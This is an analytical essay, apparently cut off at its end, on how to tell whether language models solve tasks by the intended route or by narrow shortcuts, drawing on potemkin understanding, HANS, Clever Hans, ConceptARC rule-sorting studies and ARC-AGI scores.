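A comparable doubt applies to principled understanding. Beckmann and Queloz say that the addition circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding", partly because it relies on true facts of geometry and unifies many separate sums. But the pupil who adds digits also relies on a true fact, about the remainders of powers of ten, and may not know it. The network can compute what the answer would have been if one of the numbers had been different, but not if the modulus had been 100, because it has only ever had one modulus. The network is therefore a good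 example of using a concept across cases, but a much weaker example of grasping why an answer is right.

In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models contain many mechanisms of uneven quality, which may support or suppress one another. They conclude that understanding requires reliable mechanisms that the model also uses on the right occasions and that control the output. The Othello network seems to fall short of this towards the end of a game, when it relies less on its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues suspected that simpler shortcuts take over once few moves remain.

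### Reasons to want human-like routes

People have to rely on language models, and this would be easier if the models used human-like methods. In people, one ability is usually a good sign of others. For example, we expect a doctor who can explain a diagnosis to also be able to say how the illness will develop and notice when a treatment isn't working. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this assumption is unsafe with language models, because separate mechanisms may produce abilities that go together in people, so a model could explain an illness well but predict its course badly.

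They give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case. She can't tell from its 95% score on a diagnosis test whether to believe it this time. She might look at how the model did on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on the cause of the illness, which is what she is trying to find out. So she needs to know something about how the model reached its answer.

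Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a doctor using a model needs its inner machinery to be reliable, but not to resemble her own. This seems right in principle, but she can't inspect that machinery during an appointment. If she knew that the model reasoned roughly as her colleagues do, from symptoms to a disease and from the disease to further symptoms, she could use what she knows about colleagues to guess where it might go wrong. Likeness would then be useful indirect evidence about the model's reliability, though she could still trust a strange method that specialists had examined thoroughly.

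Correction also depends on a shared method. If a child says that 8 + 7 on a clock is 15, the teacher can see that the child forgot to subtract 12. A network that adds with dials does not use that step. Its most likely mistakes are the numbers next to the right answer, since those have the next-highest scores, and telling it to subtract 12 would not prevent them. Someone who works with a system every day has to know what kinds of mistakes it makes, and will learn this faster if those mistakes resemble human ones.

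Whether a model works the way people do matters more directly to scientists who use models to study people. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that a network which predicts human behaviour need not be a model of the human mind, and mentions that such networks need vastly more data than people to perform as well. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, is more hopeful, arguing that experiments that carefully control a model's training data could still help to test theories of how people acquire language. This dispute is about what we can learn about people from models. A method that no human uses could be an excellent way to do arithmetic even though it would be a poor explanation of how people do it.

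Beger and colleagues set out to measure humanlike abstraction, so for them an unintended rule is a mismatch with human abstraction rather than an error. The mismatch may still be a good reason not to expect a model to generalise as a person would.

### When the target is what someone meant

The generality criterion works well for arithmetic because everybody agrees on what counts as a right answer. For example, 8 + 7 modulo 12 is 3, and any method that gives the right answer for every pair of numbers is as good as any other. The criterion is harder to apply to instructions, because what counts as right depends on what the speaker meant.

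Suppose a manager tells an assistant, which may be a person or a program, to send a reminder a month before each deadline. She means the same date in the previous month, but the assistant counts back thirty days. For a deadline of 1 May, both methods give 1 April. For a deadline of 1 April, the assistant sends the reminder on 2 March instead of 1 March.

Counting back thirty days is a completely general method that gives an answer for every date. But it reliably computes something other than what the manager asked for, so its generality doesn't help. We can't apply the criterion until we know which answers she would count as right, and that depends on what she meant by "a month". In this case, using a different method amounts to interpreting the instruction differently.

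The same is true of Claude's rule for the middle colour, which counts as narrow only because the puzzle was about position. The demonstrations couldn't settle what the puzzle was about without the designers' intention, because, as Wu notes, a few examples don't pick out a single rule if any rule is allowed.

But an unusual way of carrying out an instruction is not always a misunderstanding. The assistant might find the right date by searching a list of every date in the century, each paired with the same date a month earlier. This is odd and inefficient, but for every deadline in that century it gives the date the manager had in mind. Objecting that she would have done it differently would be chauvinism again. It is more useful to ask whether the procedure would give a different answer from the one she intended in some case that her instruction covers.

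With everyday words, it can be difficult to answer that question without considering how people use them. Usage, rather than anything like a proof, settles whether a spoon that sticks out of a mug is "in" the mug, or whether a desk with one neat pile of paper is "tidy", to the extent that anything does. A model might track that usage by very unhuman means, and if it did so reliably, those means would not count against its understanding. But if it relied on cues that people ignore, such as the proportion of the spoon below the rim, it would probably disagree with them about some spoons. It would then be wrong about what "in" means, even if its own rule were simpler and more consistent than ours.

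## What can a finite set of tests rule out?

A tester checking whether a system ever departs from the intended procedure can try only some of the cases, and however many answers are right, other rules would have given the same ones. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added numbers below 57. He then defines an operation called "quus", which gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both addition and quus, even though addition gives 125 for 68 and 57 and quus gives 5.

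Kripke asks what fact about a person could make it true that they meant addition and not quus, even if we knew everything about their past behaviour and state of mind. A tester only needs to know which rule will produce the next answers, but many rules can fit the answers already given. Suppose a concept covers thirty yes-or-no questions and a test uses twenty of them. A perfect score leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible ways of answering the other ten, only one of which is entirely correct.

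Teachers face the same problem, yet nobody worries that a pupil who passes an arithmetic exam has been using quus.

### Why exams work for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains this by noting that people misunderstand concepts in only a few of the possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the likely mistakes can choose a few questions that expose them.

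To make this precise, they take the set *X* of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns each piece of text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is then a set of questions *S*, with none to spare, such that:

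if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

In other words, a person who gets the keystone right must have the right concept. Suppose, to invent a small example, that people misunderstand "haiku" in only two ways:

| Rule for what counts as a haiku | 5-7-5 poem, regular spelling | 4-4-4 poem, regular spelling | 5-7-5 poem, many silent e's |
|---|---|---|---|
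| 5-7-5 syllables (correct) | yes | no | yes |
| 5-8-5 syllables | no | no | no |
| Any three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5 groups of vowel letters | yes | no | no |

The first two poems form a keystone for people because the first rules out the 5-8-5 rule and the second rules out the rule that accepts any three lines. The rule in the bottom row counts groups of vowel letters, so it gives "alone" three syllables instead of two. Few people would hold such a rule, but a system that receives spelling instead of sound might. A system using this rule passes the keystone but rejects a genuine haiku.

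Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They show that a keystone for people is a valid test for models if *M* = *H*, where *M* is the set of interpretations that language models might have. This condition is stricter than it needs to be. If a model required lines of six, six and six syllables, its misunderstanding would be one that people don't have, but the first poem would still expose it. A test fails only if a model might have a wrong interpretation that gives the right answer to every question.

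Models make some mistakes that someone writing a test for people would hardly think to check for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. It may name a celebrity's parent but, when given the parent, fail to name the celebrity.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as a keystone because they assumed that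 people who can define a concept can also use it. They then set the models three kinds of task.

In the classification task, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it had to write an instance that met constraints such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change or complete an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But given a poem whose first line ended in "out", it completed the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked it separately about the two words, it seemed to recognise that they don't rhyme.

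When a model had defined the concept correctly, the average failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The generating and editing rates are the share of tasks the models got wrong. For classifying, the researchers doubled that share so that guessing, which gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples.

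*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling inflates the results. It then halves all three figures, which makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were. In the conference edition, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates they list for the seven models still average 0.55.

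### What a wrong answer shows

By the formal definition, a model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone set correctly but gets even one other answer wrong, since its interpretation then differs from the correct one. Applied to people, this would mean that a poet who miscounts one line doesn't know what a haiku is. The framework avoids that result by comparing human competence, meaning the concepts people hold regardless of slips, with model performance, meaning the answers a model actually gives.

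Models could also fail some of the tasks for reasons that had little to do with the concept. One kind of game-theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player could do better without another doing worse) and no number used twice. Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake filling in the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generating task in game theory, but only 18% of those on psychological biases.

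The examples for classifying biases were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41% of these cases but only 9% of the game-theory examples, where the answers follow from definitions. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to how well the model grasped the two sets of concepts.

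A comparison with people would have helped, but nobody gave people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues judged "qualitatively" that the tasks were not too hard for people, and published a selection of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. The "soft" example is convincing, but it is much less obvious that everyone who can define an enthymeme (an argument with an unstated premise) would classify ten examples without error. The LessWrong reply objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, though its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. This is a good objection to using definitions as keystones, but not to keystones in general.

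The researchers partly anticipated this objection by simulating larger keystones. When the keystone required only a correct definition, models answered all ten further classification questions correctly in 19% of cases. When it also included four correct classifications, this rose to 40%. They call the gain modest, but ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. If the answers were independent, a system that was right 91% of the time would get all ten right in only about 40% of attempts. Keller and Eisenmann object more generally to treating a cognitive capacity as something a system either has or lacks, because then any significant gap between models and people would prove that the models lack it. They point out that such capacities come in degrees and vary among people too.

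One way to tell a settled misconception from a slip is to check whether the model's answers are consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate query whether what they had written was an example. Halving their published scores, which are doubled, shows that GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, less than 2%. A model that contradicts itself as often as GPT-4o doesn't have a single interpretation of the concept that we could compare with the correct one. It may use one mechanism to write examples and another to judge them, which would fit Queloz and Beckmann's account of models as collections of uneven mechanisms.

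Newer models also make mistakes with definitions, but the mistakes can be hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified. No model caught the problem in 69 of the falsified definitions, 62 of which were structural falsifications, such as leaving out part of the original. For instance, the definition of "conversational" was missing the words "between the user and the system". The paper acknowledges that people would also find such omissions hard to spot.

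Claude Opus 4.6 accepted one incomplete definition, but in its reasoning it supplied the part the researchers had removed, that pages are loaded into main memory "only when they are referenced". It apparently knew the right definition and read it into the faulty one, as a generous human reader might, so its wrong answer is poor evidence that it lacked the concept. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis that also examines models under controlled tests, is less favourable to them. It reports "conceptual inconsistency" and argues that high scores on some benchmarks may hide failures to generalise.

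### Questions that separate two routes

A wrong answer is more informative if it comes from a discriminating test, which is a question the tester chose because two particular routes would give different answers. The strip 4 1 8 was such a test for Claude's middle-colour rule, but 1 4 8 was not.

The best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a commission of experts investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers, and with questioners the horse couldn't see. Hans mostly failed both tests. He had been watching for tiny movements that people made without realising it when the taps reached the right number. Harder sums would not have revealed this, because Hans could get any sum right as long as someone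 he could see knew the answer.

The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* compares language models to the horse Clever Hans, and cites an experiment from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). The experiment tested natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But a model that relied on the second method would also wrongly conclude that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

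They had good reason to suspect that models used this shortcut. In MNLI, the large collection of sentence pairs on which they trained their models, 2,158 examples supported it and only 261 contradicted it. In about half of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle those by learning a further shortcut about "not". A model seemed just as likely to learn two narrower shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, which leads the model to infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The other is to assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit within it, which leads the model to infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

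The test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs. A model that takes a shortcut would get half of them right and half wrong. The researchers tried to rule out other explanations for failure. Every noun was a plausible subject or object for its verb, so judging which event was more likely wouldn't help or hurt a model, and every verb had appeared at least 50 times in the training data in the relevant constructions.

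All four models tested, including Google's BERT, did well on ordinary MNLI questions and on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, they mostly scored below 10%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so scores this low are better evidence of a shortcut than scores near chance would have been. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

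Models can also reach similar scores on the ordinary test by different routes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data, varying only random details of the training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, the ordinary test, but on examples that swapped subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group of copies as relying on syntax and the other as relying on something like a "bag of words", meaning the words without their order.

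BERT is very small by current standards, and these results don't show whether newer models take the same shortcuts. Since HANS is public, a newer model could also have learned from its examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that adding similar examples to the training data made the failures less severe.

### How much a pass is worth

We can put rough numbers on the advantage of a discriminating test. Suppose a tester considers two routes equally likely at the start. On ordinary questions, a system using the intended route succeeds 95% of the time, because it sometimes slips, and a system using the rival route succeeds 90% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended route by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. After ten passes in a row:

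(0.95/0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72

Odds of 1.72 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 63%, so ten correct answers have barely moved the tester from even odds. Now suppose the tester uses questions on which the rival succeeds only 20% of the time. After three passes:

(0.95/0.20)³ ≈ 107

Odds of 107 to 1 correspond to about 99%. It would take 87 ordinary passes in a row to get that far.

The tester can use the same method to weigh a failure. A system on the intended route fails a discriminating question 5% of the time, and one on the rival route fails it 80% of the time, so each failure divides the odds of the intended route by 16. If the system had passed only two of the three questions, the probability of the intended route would be about 59% instead of 99%, and the tester would still slightly favour it. If the tester had assumed that a system on the intended route never slips, one failure would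 have ruled that route out, as it in effect does under the formal definition of a potemkin.

These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each question provides independent evidence. In practice, questions can be too similar to be independent. HANS has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of its 30 templates, and a model that has a rule for one template will probably treat all 1,000 pairs alike.

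### Rivals nobody has thought of

The 99% comes from comparing only the two routes the tester had in mind. Suppose a third route was as likely as the others at the start and also succeeds 95% of the time on the discriminating questions. After three passes, the intended route and the third route each have a probability of only about 50%. More questions of that kind will not separate them, however many the tester asks. The tester has to think of the third route or happen on a question that exposes it.

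Random sampling offers some protection against rival rules that nobody has thought of. If a rule gives the wrong answer in 1% of a large pool of cases, its chance of answering 300 randomly chosen ones correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A long run of correct answers is therefore evidence against every rule that fails often in that pool. But it is little evidence about cases that the pool rarely or never includes. The 100 copies of BERT performed almost identically on questions from the same pool as their training data, which had few examples that contradicted the shortcuts. Similarly, someone using quus would pass any number of random tests on numbers below 57.

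Testers can also change a question in ways that should not affect the answer. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, had GPT-3.5 paraphrase questions or translate them into other languages, and checked whether it answered its own versions the same way as the originals. The test measured consistency, not accuracy, so a model that wrongly named Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German would pass. GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, was often inconsistent even about simple facts.

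The tester needs to know which features are irrelevant for this kind of test, but not which of them the system might be using. In the middle-colour puzzle, renumbering the colours could have exposed Claude's rule even if nobody had thought of a rule about the second-smallest code. Rewording the instructions would not have exposed it.

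## How often do models get correct answers from unintended rules?

When OpenAI's o3 solved a ConceptARC puzzle, it gave an unintended rule about 27% of the time, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues calculated these figures by reading thousands of stated rules and sorting them by hand.

### Sorting the rules

ConceptARC has 160 tasks with three test grids each, which makes 480 items. For every item, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt at stating a rule and producing the output grid. The models received the grids as digits in some runs and as images in others, and in some runs they could write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study by Moskvichev and colleagues, whose participants worked from pictures. With three guesses per item, they solved 83% to 97% of items, depending on the concept. They solved 73.0% on their first guess,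 which is the fairer comparison with the models' single attempt.

One researcher compared each rule with the designers' own, a second checked the verdict, and the team discussed doubtful cases. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and keep the rest. Claude gave almost exactly this rule, so the team labelled it correct-intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. This counts as correct-unintended because it fits every demonstration, though it gave the wrong grid on the test. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which counts as incorrect because it doesn't fit all the demonstrations.

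Other unintended rules show that a model can make progress on a puzzle without using the intended concept. In a puzzle about cleaning up stray cells around an object, o3 recoloured each cell to match the majority of its four neighbours, without identifying the object. In a puzzle about above and below, it looked for the colour with the largest code number, which happened to mark the right cells in both demonstrations. Models' rules mentioned cells, rows and values more often than people's rules, which more often mentioned shapes, lines and squares.

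### Correct grids and the rules behind them

With digits as input, medium reasoning effort and no Python, o3 produced the correct grid for 77.1% of items, slightly more than people did. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. With Python, o3 scored 75.6%. The table uses runs with Python for all three models because the team sorted Claude's and Gemini's rules only for those runs. The last four columns are shares of each solver's correct grids.

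| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

For o3 and Gemini, a little over 27% of correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. Without Python, o3's share rose to about 32%.

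It may seem strange that an incorrect rule could accompany a correct grid at all. But a rule can fail on one of the demonstrations and still work on the test grid. Across all its items, o3's grid matched its stated rule 98% of the time, so most of these cases were probably faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. (Whether a stated rule is the one a model really used is a further question.)

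### Unintended rules fail more often

The published percentages also let us work out how often each kind of rule led to a correct grid:

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% (264 of 275) | 55% (76 of 137) | 35% (23 of 65) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% (210 of 221) | 54% (57 of 105) | 16% (23 of 147) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% (212 of 276) | 36% (25 of 70) | 24% (24 of 102) |

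All the rules in the middle column fit the demonstrations, but o3's and Gemini's gave the right answer on a new grid only a little more than half the time, so many of these rules were evidently narrow. Nobody chose the test grids to separate these rules from the intended ones, but the grids happened to do so for almost half of o3's unintended rules.

Hard puzzles could explain part of this difference, since they might both push models towards unintended rules and make any rule difficult to carry out. The puzzles about which shape is on top of a stack were among the hardest for the models, and 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations in these puzzles were unintended. But o3's grids nearly always matched its rules, so its failures came mostly from the rules themselves.

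Claude's lower success with intended rules is partly due to formatting errors. It sometimes wrote the right grid in the wrong format, for example with extra brackets. Accepting such answers would have raised its score from 55.0% to 59.2%, and from 60.2% to 72.5% in the run without Python.

The 27% understates how often o3 missed the intended abstraction, because unintended rules are also common among wrong answers. The model gave the correct grid for 76% of all items but stated the intended rule for only 57%.

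### With images, scores are too low

When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy instead understated how often they stated the intended rule. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of items but produced correct grids for only 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and Claude's were 14.4% and 6.9%.

The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. About half of o3's answers and three-quarters of Gemini's contained at least one such visual error. o3 did much better with Python, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the picture. Without Python, only 5.6% of its grids were correct.

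Judged by its grids alone, o3 appears to grasp 76% of these puzzles from digits and 29% from pictures. Judged by its rules, the figures are 57% and 40%. Much of what looked like a failure to find the abstraction with pictures was a failure to see the grid or copy it out.

### How good is the comparison with people?

Sorting rules takes judgement, so four members of the team independently labelled the same 192 rules to measure how often they agreed. On average, two of them agreed 84.8% of the time. Disagreements at that rate could easily move the 27% by a few points, but they could create the whole gap between models and people only if they mostly shifted the results in one direction.

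The human rules that nobody could classify are a bigger problem. They make up about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and the 7% figure counts none of them as unintended. If we leave them out, the human figure becomes 9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, because some people may have written vague rules just because they were in a hurry. But the size of the gap between people and o3 still depends on which rules those people had in mind.

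People and models also described their rules under different conditions. Moskvichev and colleagues asked participants for a description only after they had solved the item, so there are no human rules for wrong answers. They also excluded 55 of the 482 people who started, because their explanations were empty or nonsensical. The models had to state a rule for every item, without similar screening.

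Moreover, people saw colours, while the models whose rules we are comparing saw digits. A person given the middle-colour puzzle as 1 4 8 might also notice that the digits go up. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digit version shows humanlike abstraction. Their evidence counts against that assumption whatever people would do with digits. It gives less support to the broader claim that models are more prone to shortcuts than people, because the two groups had different shortcuts available.

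The labels also varied between runs. When each model attempted 48 items three times, its overall shares of intended and unintended rules stayed about the same, but only 54% to 56% of items got the same label all three times. So it would be misleading to talk about *the* rule o3 has for a given puzzle, since it may find the intended rule on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

### Do newer models depend on the digits?

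o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger models. Beger and colleagues didn't repeat the sorting for any of these, but they did try a version of the renumbering test on GPT-5.2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "#" for 4, which removes the numerical order and leaves the puzzle otherwise unchanged. On the public evaluation puzzles of the original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 23% to 15%.

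A rule about positions or shapes should work equally well with symbols, so a drop of this size suggests that the model's performance depends on the digits. But GPT-5.2 may have been worse at reading the symbols because it had seen many grids of digits in training and few of punctuation, so the drop doesn't show that it was comparing the digits' values. Since it still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without digits, most of its successes can't have depended on numerical shortcuts.

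### Asking for the same rule more than once

A narrow rule has a fair chance of succeeding on a single test grid. Two later studies reduced that chance by testing each rule several times.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. As well as producing the usual grid, a model had to use the rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out
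- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

Gemini 3.1 Pro got 89% of the usual grids right but succeeded at all five other tasks on only 58% of puzzles. On the same two measures, GPT-5.4 scored 84% and 47%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88% and 38%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the usual grids, 63%, but its 39% on all five other tasks was slightly above Claude's.

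Some of the fall is expected, because anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will pass all five tasks less often than any one of them. GPT-5.4 passed each task between 74% and 85% of the time. If its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five on 34% of puzzles, but it did so on 47%. It tended to fail several tasks on the same puzzles, as we would expect if it hadn't worked out some of the rules.

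The programs help distinguish an unintended rule from a slip. Sometimes a model wrote a program that passed every example in the original puzzle, then gave a wrong answer on one of the other tasks. In about 21% of these errors, the wrong answer agreed with the program, so the model seems to have been following a consistent rule that fitted the puzzle but wasn't the intended one. In the other 79%, the answer contradicted the program, which Beger and colleagues take as evidence of potemkin understanding. However, each task took place in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations and may have inferred a different one, as models did between runs on ConceptARC.

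The team also wrote 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training. The models got between 17% and 64% of the ordinary grids right and passed all five tasks on at most 8% of the puzzles. The new puzzles were probably harder, and the team didn't give people the five tasks, checking only that at least one colleague could solve the ordinary version of each puzzle. We therefore don't know how far short of people these models fall.

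In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used the ordinary task but with more test grids. They wrote a program that generates puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. For example, it can take a yellow frame surrounded by red dots, select whatever is inside the frame and turn it green. They used the program to make 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's sixteen concepts. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids.

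The tests covered only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so the strongest commercial systems are missing. The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of puzzles but all ten for only 23%.

If the model had, for each puzzle, either applied the right rule perfectly or got every grid wrong, it would have solved all ten grids for about 63% of puzzles. If it had the same chance of success on every grid, whatever the puzzle, it would have solved all ten for only about 1%. The actual figure lies between the two. A mixture of good rules and narrow ones would produce such a result, but so could occasional slips by a model with the right rule.

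Since Mondorf and colleagues didn't collect the models' rules, their scores can't distinguish between these explanations. They also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles' own demonstrations. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of puzzles with three demonstrations per puzzle, and for 58% with 24. The extra demonstrations may have helped by ruling out narrow rules that happen to fit the first three, though more examples improve most kinds of learning.

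### What the models group together

Mondorf and colleagues also examined which puzzles Qwen3.5-27B represents in similar ways. They recorded the network's activity just after it had read the third demonstration, then measured how often two puzzles with the same label produced more similar activity than two with different labels. If the label made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time. In the layer where the grouping was clearest, it happened 73.4% of the time when puzzles were labelled by action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% of the time when they were labelled by ConceptARC concept, such as "inside and outside".

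The grouping by action wasn't just due to similar-looking grids, since it fell by less than two points when the researchers compared only puzzles with similar visual features. So the model seems to represent something general, though not mainly what the benchmark's designers chose to test. This is weaker evidence of an unintended route than it may appear, because a solver needs both the action and the concept to recolour whatever is inside a frame, and people might also sort these puzzles by what happens to the objects. The researchers also note that they haven't shown that the model relies on this grouping when it answers.

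### People's own shortcuts

People use the intended rule less reliably on everyday questions than the ConceptARC results suggest. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, gave such questions to people and language models and found that the models were sometimes right for the wrong reason and sometimes made glaring mistakes, often in humanlike ways.

In a later paper, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models. Each question described a small scene and offered two ways to complete it. People chose the better one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly everyone could say what happens to soup on a stove when Ali turns the stove on. But when the soup was on the table, people often said that turning on the stove would warm the soup.

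The second question helps show how people got the first one right. Someone who keeps track of where the soup is will get both right, but someone who just associates stoves with warmth will get only the first. Correct answers to the first question therefore don't show that people pictured the scene as the researchers intended. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors, because a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, and some defended them. Some of the mistakes may be reasonable, though, since a reader of a three-sentence story might well assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the soup.

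The models tended to make more errors on the same kinds of question. Google's small gemma-4-12b made the errors most like people's, but was right only 61% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above people, but their errors were less like people's. When Studdiford and Lupyan altered the activity of individual neurons in the models, they found that the resemblance to people depended mostly on neurons that respond to particular content, such as the objects in the scene, rather than to its abstract structure. They conclude that people, too, rely heavily on matching patterns. They couldn't do the same experiment on people, so they are inferring this from similar errors, which can have different causes.

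Even so, their behavioural results are a good reason to measure how often people use the intended route rather than assume they always do. A shortcut that people share may also do little harm in everyday use, since the person relying on the model would expect the answer the model gives.

### What current ARC scores measure

Scores on ARC puzzles have risen a lot since o3. Beger and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, meaning the best models have almost no room left to improve. They also note reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 had trained on its public training puzzles. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games that a model has to figure out by playing.

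In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long histories.

An earlier OpenAI model showed the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed its history once it grew long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings. As with o3 and the images, the low score had understated what the model could do.

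A game gives a narrow rule more chances to fail than a single grid, because the player has to make many moves and later levels can change the situation. Astra's success is therefore better evidence of a general method than one correct grid would be. But ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* compares models by performance and cost per task, and a model could do well on both with rules that suit only the games in the test. To check whether Astra did this, testers would have to read its account of how each game works, as Beger's team did with the grids, or change how a game looks while keeping its rules.

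## Can a model's explanations or internal workings show its route?

A tester who suspects that a model is using the colour codes can renumber the colours and see whether its answers change. The tester could also ask the model how it got an answer, or examine the network while it produces one. The figures for unintended rules on ConceptARC come from asking the models, so they are only as reliable as the models' descriptions of what they did.

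### Consistent explanations and faithful ones

A faithful explanation describes how the system actually produced its answer. An explanation can fit the answer perfectly without being faithful. For example, a pupil who copies the answer to a sum from a neighbour can then write out flawless working that leads to it, even though the pupil didn't get the answer that way.

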